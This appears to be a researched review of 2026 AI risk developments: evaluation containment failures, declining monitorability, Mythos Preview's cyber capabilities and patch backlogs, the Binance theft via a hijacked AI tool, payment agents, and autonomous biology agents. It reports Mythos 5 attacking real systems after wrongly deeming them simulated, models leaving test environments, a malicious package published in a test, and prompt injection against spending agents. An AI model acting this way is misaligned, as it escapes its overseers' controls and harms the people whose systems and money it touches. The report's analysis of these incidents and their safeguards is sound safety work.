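Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a test. OpenAI has reported that a model said it suspected it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. Most of these suspicions presumably did no harm, but Mythos 5 justified its attack by a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. That is a reason to count harmful acts in a test as evidence even when the model claims it knew that nothing was real, as UK AISI now recommends to other testers.

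Monitoring agents in use also depends on what models reveal. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tracks the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. UK AISI predicted in May that these properties would erode, and the new results indicate that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The results are more direct evidence that exposure is outgrowing safeguards than any single incident, because they come from a government body that checks successive models before release. However, they don't show that monitors already miss more harm than they used to.

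### Repairs and outside review

Anthropic had partly anticipated this. In April, it concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", partly because its own staff were running so many agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, and the next failure occurred there.

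After July, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. It also wants them to use instructions instead of descriptions, such as "You should not access the internet" where the old prompts said there was no access. This is a sensible change because a false description had given the models a reason to doubt what they saw, and an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

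UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests too, for about two months. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. The containment failure had also reduced how much evaluation the government could do while developers kept releasing models.

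Nearly all the analysis so far comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. UK AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed each other's findings on the UK incident, but both have an interest in the result. METR is meant to provide an independent view. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts. As of early December, METR did not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

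METR has published a narrower review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report using only the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had taken on the review before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect different terms in future.

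## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted release and the time needed to repair software

On 7 April 2026, months before it discovered those break-ins, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the Mythos 5 that later attacked real systems in tests. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers obtained a similar model. This could only work if repairs kept up with the discovery of flaws.

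### Why Anthropic held the model back

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities in a few weeks that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also wrote many exploits without human guidance.

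Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, perhaps including less careful ones. It also lacked safeguards that could block attacks while letting ordinary customers use the model. So it started Project Glasswing, which gave early access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company had added about 150 organisations in June, in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

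### What the UK institute tested

The main outside check is UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to go from exploring the network to controlling it fully. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

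With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the network in six of ten attempts. That difference alone could be luck, but the newer version also finished a second, industrial-themed network that no model had completed before.

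The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the test understated the model's ability in one respect, because the institute limited how much text the model could process in each attempt and performance was still rising at that limit.

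The institute's challenges are also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, even on a small budget, so they can't measure how much better the next model is.

### A jump in exploiting flaws

Some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

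Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on several tests.

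The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview gave them five findings, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

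Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Fewer false alarms would be valuable, because a person has to check each report. The model's judgement of severity looks less impressive. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help deciding which flaws matter most, but anyone can compare the published ratings.

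### From discovery to installation

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has confirmed that it is real, the software's maintainers have written and tested a fix, and users have received and installed it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker create a convincing fake website for a bank. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but a company that built wolfSSL into a router still has to put the new version into its own software, and the router's owner has to install that update.

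Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source projects it scans itself. The table compares the November count with the May figures in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The weekly averages come from these two sets of figures.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
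| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The number of reported flaws without a recorded fix rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, many of the flaws are minor, and some reports are wrong. More than 3,200 reports went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed also doubled, from 6% to 12%. Still, the backlog is growing, and the count excludes the time users take to install a fix after maintainers publish it.

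Findings also wait to be reported to maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that maintainers wouldn't bother to fix, but Anthropic says it hasn't reported many other confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

Writing a fix looks quick by comparison. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave an average of two weeks for a serious flaw. But maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. That average leaves out slow repairs that were still unfinished, so the true figure must be longer. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers already swamped with poor AI-written bug reports, had asked Anthropic to slow down.

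Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, managed much better with the same model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's own engineers know the code and control the release. Anthropic's business customers also fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable public model, mostly because they were repairing their own code. The size of the queue seems to depend more on who repairs the flaws than on which model finds them.

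Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but there is no comparable public count of how many they have fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. By convention, people who find flaws give developers about 90 days before publishing them.

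That doesn't excuse the inconsistency Garrity noticed between Anthropic's dashboard, which counted 421 fixes, and its detailed ledger, which listed only 202. Garrity also doubted the accuracy of the findings because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weaker because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to the description creates a replacement, as *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain unrepaired.

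### Why a published fix can increase the danger

Once developers publish a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is then in more danger than before. This analysis used to take weeks of specialist work, which gave users time to update.

In the Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that time remains. They gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for part of Firefox, and it produced working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour. The median wait between a fix appearing in Firefox's public code and reaching users was 19 days.

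An update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of company computers that use Microsoft's automatic update service, and a forced restart comes on day eleven. Mythos Preview needed less time than that to write eight exploits for Windows. Xiao and colleagues tested only exploit writing, and an attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection. But writing exploits had been a major obstacle because few people had the skills for it.

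By late October, this ability was no longer limited to restricted models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used Firefox fixes that users hadn't yet received to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each Glasswing fix therefore protects people who update promptly, but also gives attackers a clue they can use against those who don't.

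Mozilla has responded by issuing small updates about once a week instead of once a month. Xiao and colleagues also recommend writing critical software in languages that rule out whole classes of memory errors. Users would then need fewer fixes, but rewriting old software takes years.

### A head start of weeks or months

Glasswing's partners had exclusive access to the model for about nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with classifiers that sent some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built the safeguards such a release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reported that a US directive then forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide, which would have extended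 the partners' head start for as long as the order lasted.

The partners' lead was even shorter in some respects. GPT-5.5, also from April, finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested.

After general release, the classifiers still blocked much of the dangerous work, so not everyone had the same abilities. Since October, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks, and it has moved Glasswing's members into the programme. As long as the classifiers work, approved defenders keep an advantage over anyone else who uses Anthropic's models.

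Open-weight models remove that advantage, because their developers can't enforce such blocks. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber security, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 16 October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean the gap had widened again.

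Z.ai's own results suggested a smaller gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. But Z.ai had trained the model specifically on security tasks, and Epoch AI considers CyberGym scores too close to the maximum to separate the best models. GLM-5.3 scored below both on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploitation. While selected security partners tested the model, Z.ai planned to hold back its parameters for two weeks, which is also Anthropic's optimistic average for fixing a single serious flaw.

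An open-weight equivalent would be due in October or early November 2026, six or seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend, and UK AISI cautions that its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

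### Systems that take longer to repair

Six months is plenty of time to get a repair to Firefox users. Mozilla can find a flaw, fix it and deliver the update several times over in that period, and users only have to restart the browser.

Ordinary organisations are slower. CIS's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which the time to fully resolve a critical vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with. Forty-three days is well within six months, but organisations fully repaired only 26% of critical vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Verizon's study came out by the beginning of June, too early to show much effect from Mythos Preview, so repair was already falling behind before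 the new reports arrived.

Industrial systems are much harder to update. Parsons explains in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems* that security staff have to work closely with engineers to put safety first, so they can't follow the usual schedules for updating office computers. A plant may allow changes only during planned maintenance, and Xiao and colleagues note that some devices run software that only the manufacturer can change. Hospitals have the same problem with medical devices.

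Good figures for these delays are scarce. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) reports that Peter Jackson, a consultant at the industrial security company Dragos, finds from experience that divided ownership, unclear responsibilities and separate plant budgets routinely add three to eighteen months to repairs. This is one consultant's judgement, not a survey. If it is roughly right, the shortest delay equals about half of the open-weight interval, and the longest is almost three times the interval.

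A hypothetical water company uses pump controllers with a flaw that Mythos Preview found in May 2026. The manufacturer issues a fix in July, but the company stops its pumps for maintenance only once a year, in April. If an equivalent open-weight model is released in November, anyone who can run it could exploit the flaw for the five months until the company installs the fix. More skilled attackers could exploit it from July, when the fix reveals the flaw.

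The company can reduce the risk without touching the controllers, for instance by disconnecting them from its office network. Palo Alto Networks' *Protecting OT Environments from Frontier AI-Powered Attacks Starts with Operational Risk Prioritization* (2026) recommends virtual patching, which blocks attacks on a known flaw before they reach the vulnerable device. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has an interest in this advice. Virtual patching still makes sense for equipment that can't stop, although it doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

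Recovery after an attack can also be slow. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* reports that, in a survey of industrial organisations, 19% of incidents took more than a month to fix and 3% took more than a year.

### Who gains from early access

The case for early access is that attackers and defenders would otherwise have started at the same time. Restricting the model only delays attackers until they get a similar one, but flaws repaired in the meantime stay repaired. The benefits also extend beyond the partners, since everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 fixes. Mozilla's title expresses the larger hope that, if the number of zero-days (flaws the developers don't yet know about) is finite, defenders might eventually find nearly all of them.

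Others doubt that restricting access achieves much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cyber security agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that it is too late to keep such abilities away from malicious users. This is slightly overstated, because CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A six-month delay is useful, but only if defenders can make use of the time.

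Most defenders were outside the programme. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after June, whereas Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Being outside matters less for an organisation whose suppliers are members. A hospital that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's access, but that access doesn't help protect its in-house appointment software or an old infusion pump that no longer receives updates.

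Money could widen this divide. In UK AISI's tests, the model's results kept improving as it processed more text, which costs more. Drew Breunig argued from this that defenders must spend more on finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend on exploiting them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). A large bank can afford that more easily than a small charity, which can't. Shared software eases the problem, because one well-funded search of a common library protects all its users. But the argument leaves out repair, and a defender who outspends every attacker on searching still gains little if the reported flaws wait in a queue to be fixed.

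Early access has therefore favoured defenders who can repair their own code and deliver the fixes quickly. It may have made the past few months more dangerous for those who install updates late, although they would have faced the same flaws eventually. A longer restriction alone would not have helped them much, because at the average pace since May, another month would have added about 100 open-source fixes, against a backlog of almost 4,500.

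More people to review and repair code would do more good. In April, Anthropic promised credits worth 25 times its donations to open-source security groups. Many partners use the credits to write fixes as well as to find flaws, but the credits don't pay volunteers to check the fixes. In June, Anthropic said that it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the repairs.

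## The Binance theft and agents that can spend money

Software repairs don't help when attackers start by deceiving employees. Hackers did this before taking about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. During the attack, they also hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. Nobody can simply reverse a cryptocurrency payment, and several companies now let AI agents make payments for their users.

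### From a job interview to the wallets

Binance published its findings on 3 November. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), an article in the security news outlet The Record, traces the attack to June, when an engineer who wanted to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned useful details about the engineer and other developers.

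In September, a fake recruiter approached a software engineer. At the second interview, the engineer had to download an assignment containing malicious code, which the computer's protective software did not detect. The code gave the hackers access to Binance's systems and let them replace legitimate tools with malicious ones. From 20 October, they used the computer to take over two more, and by 29 October they had reached critical tools for managing the exchange's wallets.

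Anyone who holds a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can sign payments from it. In *Security Incident Update*, its first statement after the theft, Binance said it had found no evidence of a leaked key. The hackers didn't need one, because they used employees' stolen credentials to send requests to an internal Binance service that signed payments. They made about 50 further payments by other means.

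Binance first suspected a single engineer's laptop, then found "additional points of breach". Chief executive Richard Teng said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). On 24 November, Bulusu (2026) reported in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that three outside firms would review the exchange's security. Most of the public information about the theft still comes from Binance.

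The FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a hacking group sponsored by North Korea. The FBI also blames the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea denies involvement, but Greig notes that the methods resemble those used in dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years.

### What the AI tool added

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the attackers used the tool to reach the wallet systems. Neither that report nor The Record's account says which model the tool used, what it could read or change, or how they took it over.

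AI may have played a large part in the theft or almost none. The hackers may have used the access they had since September to replace the tool with a malicious copy. If so, they exploited employees' trust in a familiar program, and a calendar app would have worked just as well. Or the tool may have held credentials with excess permissions, like the token at PocketOS. In that case, any administrator's script with the same access would have been just as useful to them.

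An agent that took requests in ordinary language would have been more useful to the attackers, because they could have asked it how the wallet systems worked and then had it carry out steps with its own permissions. That might have saved them weeks of exploring an unfamiliar network. In the logs, its actions would have looked like a trusted tool's normal work. Binance's description fits any of these possibilities.

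In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new thing about the theft was the victim's AI tool, not the attacker's, and that the other steps needed no AI. The history supports this, since TraderTraitor was already stealing on a huge scale and fake interviews are a standard North Korean method. Tom Robinson of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic says that even the laundering, which moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, was probably ordinary automation under human oversight.

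The June download extends Segal's argument a little, because the hackers had used the victim's interest in AI as bait months before they touched the internal tool. However, they may have used AI for steps that didn't require it, such as writing the recruiter's messages or the malicious code. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether they did.

The AI tool was a new element in the theft, but it may not have been decisive. By 29 October, the hackers controlled three computers and had valid credentials, so they might have reached the wallets without it. To show that the tool increased the loss, Binance would have to publish its permissions and a log of what it did. Without those, the theft is fairly weak evidence that AI tools increase exposure, though we can learn much more from it about containment and recovery.

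### The time it took to stop the payments

The first payments moved almost $400 million and alerted Binance. While staff investigated, $1.4 billion in bitcoin left the exchange, and the total eventually reached $6.34 billion. About 94% of the money was taken after those first payments.

ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) describes a theft "within minutes", but Radar Digital reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. The Record's account of an alert, an investigation and then dozens of further payments fits the longer figure better. Binance says it lost valuable time because staff had to work out, during the attack, how to revoke the relevant access and authorisations.

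At Binance, people found out about the theft early but couldn't stop it, so detection delay alone would badly understate the damage. OpenAI was also slow to stop its agents after the alert of 19 July. A rehearsal might have revealed the missing procedure at either company.

A limit on the rate of payments would have helped even without a rehearsal. If the wallets could have sent no more than $500 million an hour, they could have lost at most $2 billion in four hours. The limit would have to be outside the systems the hackers controlled, or they could have raised it. It would also delay some honest customers on busy days, but that seems minor compared with an irreversible payment of $1.4 billion.

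Binance says it has since strengthened its wallet controls and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. A detection tool needs to read a lot of internal data, so attackers could target it too. But it doesn't need permission to make payments, and withholding that permission would limit what a second hijacking could achieve.

### Frozen money and replaced money

Within a week, Binance had repaid almost everything its customers were owed, but most of the stolen money was still out of reach.

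| Part of the money | Amount | Where it was in early November |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss | In places where the thieves could not move it |
| Not frozen | About $3.5 billion, or 55% | With the thieves or their launderers |
| Replaced | About 98% of the affected tokens | Back in Binance's reserves, at the company's expense |

Tracing the stolen money was easier than freezing it, because anyone can read a blockchain's public ledger. Elliptic followed the money through about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions on 11 blockchains. Freezing it requires someone who can refuse a transfer. An exchange can lock an account, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can block an address, but bitcoin and ether have no issuer who can do this. That is probably why the thieves converted the money mainly into ether, as the FBI observed.

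The FBI published a list of the thieves' wallet addresses and asked the industry to block them. Several platforms replied that they were decentralised and couldn't stop anyone from making transactions. Lists also go out of date quickly, and Elliptic warned that a wallet that passes a check can receive stolen funds hours later.

Late freezes may not hurt the thieves. Greig quotes Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, who says TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. After that, the launderers bear the risk of a freeze. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director at the FBI, thinks about half the money has moved so often that recovering more will be incredibly difficult.

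Binance covered the loss with its emergency fund for users, part of an insurance fund for futures trading, and its own treasury. Binance (2026) put the share replaced at 90% on 31 October. The remaining 10% consisted of less common tokens, which take longer to buy in large amounts. EconoTimes' *Binance Says It Replenished 95% of Its Estimated $6.3 Billion Loss* (2026) put the share at 95% on 1 November. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026) reported 98% "by Oct. 31", which conflicts with the company's earlier statements. Together, these reports suggest that Binance reached 98% in early November.

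None of this reversed the theft. When Railway restored PocketOS's database, PocketOS got back what it had lost and nobody else had to give anything up. A backup of Binance's records would show who owned which coins on 29 October, but it wouldn't recover the coins, because somebody else now has them. Binance could only buy replacements. That moved the loss from its customers to Binance and used up money it had set aside for future emergencies, and a smaller firm might have gone bankrupt.

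Binance restored customers' balances before it regained their trust. It reopened withdrawals on 1 November, and 채 (2026), in *바이낸스, 도난 토큰 98% 메웠지만…출금 재개 46시간 동안 52억 달러 순유출*, reports that customers withdrew $5.2 billion more than they deposited over the next 46 hours. They were moving their own money, so this wasn't a further loss. Some may only have needed funds they had been unable to reach for days. But many evidently didn't wait for the company's promised cryptographic proof that its reserves were complete, which took 40 to 50 hours to compute and wasn't due until 3 November.

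### Agents with access to a user's money

The Binance hackers had to break in before they could send payments, but a personal agent may already have permission to send them because its user connected the account. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them on 2 December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month. Their main competitor is Meta's Muse. In CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

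The 10 million figure counts accounts, not purchases, and probably includes many people who never connected a means of payment. The number of agents with a connected card and the most each can spend would measure exposure much better.

The cryptocurrency industry has gone further, and its payments are harder to undo. Two months before the theft, Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a user's account. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the service has no built-in loss limits and leaves users to set limits on subaccounts. Trust Wallet, owned by Binance's founder Changpeng Zhao, offers a similar kit. Agents can use it to make payments on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user sets, according to OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions*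 (2026).

A subaccount is a good safeguard, but the user has to set it up. If a user puts $200 in one and the agent can't reach any other money, the agent can lose at most $200, however badly it trades or whoever deceives it. People who give an agent access to their savings because it saves a few minutes don't have this protection, and they are probably the ones who most need a default limit.

It's less clear who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. In the United States, federal Regulation E limits how much consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers from a bank account. If a consumer gives someone the means of access to the account, the rule generally treats that person's transfers as authorised until the consumer tells the bank they no longer are. The rule was written with people in mind. A bank could argue that a customer who connects an agent has authorised whatever it buys, but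 the customer could reply that they didn't authorise a purchase prompted by a stranger's hidden instructions.

The potential harm looks quite different from the Binance theft. Suppose 10 million agents can spend money, instructions hidden on shopping sites reach 1% of them, and one in ten of those makes a $50 payment. The attacker collects $500,000 from 10,000 people. That is tiny next to $6.3 billion, but each victim sees only one odd purchase, so the scheme might run for weeks before anybody connected the complaints. These numbers are invented, and the most important one is the share of agents that would fall for the trick.

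### How much fraud involves AI

Figures for AI-related fraud need careful reading because they depend on which losses are counted. The Binance theft would add the whole $6.3 billion to a total that includes every crime in which an AI tool played some part, but it might add nothing to a total limited to losses that would not have happened without AI. Victims' complaints don't reliably establish AI's role, because people who send money after a phone call often can't tell whether the voice was synthetic.

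The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) reports an estimate by Binance's research arm that scams using AI are 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones. Even if that is right, AI may not be the cause of the higher profits, since the best-organised gangs would probably adopt it first and would have earned more anyway. The estimate also covers only profit per scam, so it doesn't measure what share of all losses involves AI.

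The $10.5 billion figure is even less reliable. Binance says it protected $1.98 billion from 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026, or about $86 per attempt. Nobody can observe how many of these attempts would have succeeded, and the company has an obvious interest in reporting a large number.

Figures for theft by hacking are more reliable because the money visibly leaves a wallet, but they don't show how much AI contributed. The analysis firm Chainalysis attributes almost 90% of cryptocurrency hacking losses in 2026 to North Korea. It puts the average loss per attack at $185 million, up from $50 million in 2021. Chainalysis published these figures just after the Binance theft. If the average includes that theft, it could account for much of the rise.

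AI can increase fraud by making it easier to deceive people. Binance says that it stopped 57 North Korean attempts to break in during 2026. One attempt succeeded, so about 98% failed, but the attackers still took billions. If AI-written messages and fake interviewers doubled the number of attempts and Binance's defences stayed equally good, it should expect about two successes. This concern is better supported because deceiving people clearly works, although how much AI contributes is uncertain.

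Attackers can also deceive agents. An employee who receives a strange request can phone a colleague, and a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next. Copies of the same agent, however, are likely to share a weakness, so an attacker who finds words that work on one can try them on millions. Laboratory tests show that hidden instructions can redirect agents, but there is little evidence of large losses outside the lab. Even the Binance theft may not be an example, because hackers who control a tool don't need to deceive it.

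## AI agents in biological research

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody has suggested that the finding is dangerous, but the agents worked without human input in a field where the worst harm can't be undone.

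### What the agents did and what people did

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that Anthropic's scientists assigned to AI agents in a single brief. The agents were to look through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They ran on Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious package in one of Anthropic's security tests. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open further tasks. Over 949 sessions, they scored 3,564 candidate protein families and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

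An agent made the discovery outside the main line of investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the scientific literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the newly found system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". People contributed more than that phrase suggests. They chose the enzyme family and the database, judged the reports and did all the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) also points out a discrepancy between Anthropic's documents. The announcement limits the scientists' part to the first prompt and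 the lab work, but the technical report describes a later phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". It is fair to call the 21-hour search autonomous, but not the whole project.

### Why Copenhagen researchers dispute the claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published this work but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts.

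Mestre first worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. By October, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre was not claiming that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He thought it more plausible that human direction and existing knowledge had played a larger part than the company implied. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

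Other biologists object to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and Anthropic's scientists have not shown that ART's enzyme is active.

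Outsiders can't determine who saw the repeats first until Mestre's team publishes its drafts. Anthropic could settle much of the question of whether its agents found them independently by publishing the full prompt and the agents' logs. Who was first hardly matters for exposure, though. Anthropic's data on Claude Code could not show how long agents run unattended, and this search is a documented example, even if the 21 hours covered the whole campaign and not one agent's work.

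### From computer analysis to physical work

The agents only read and analysed data. An error in this kind of work wastes some computing time, and anyone with the same data can repeat the analysis. Physical work needs materials, equipment and experienced people, and cells take days to grow no matter how fast the computer is.

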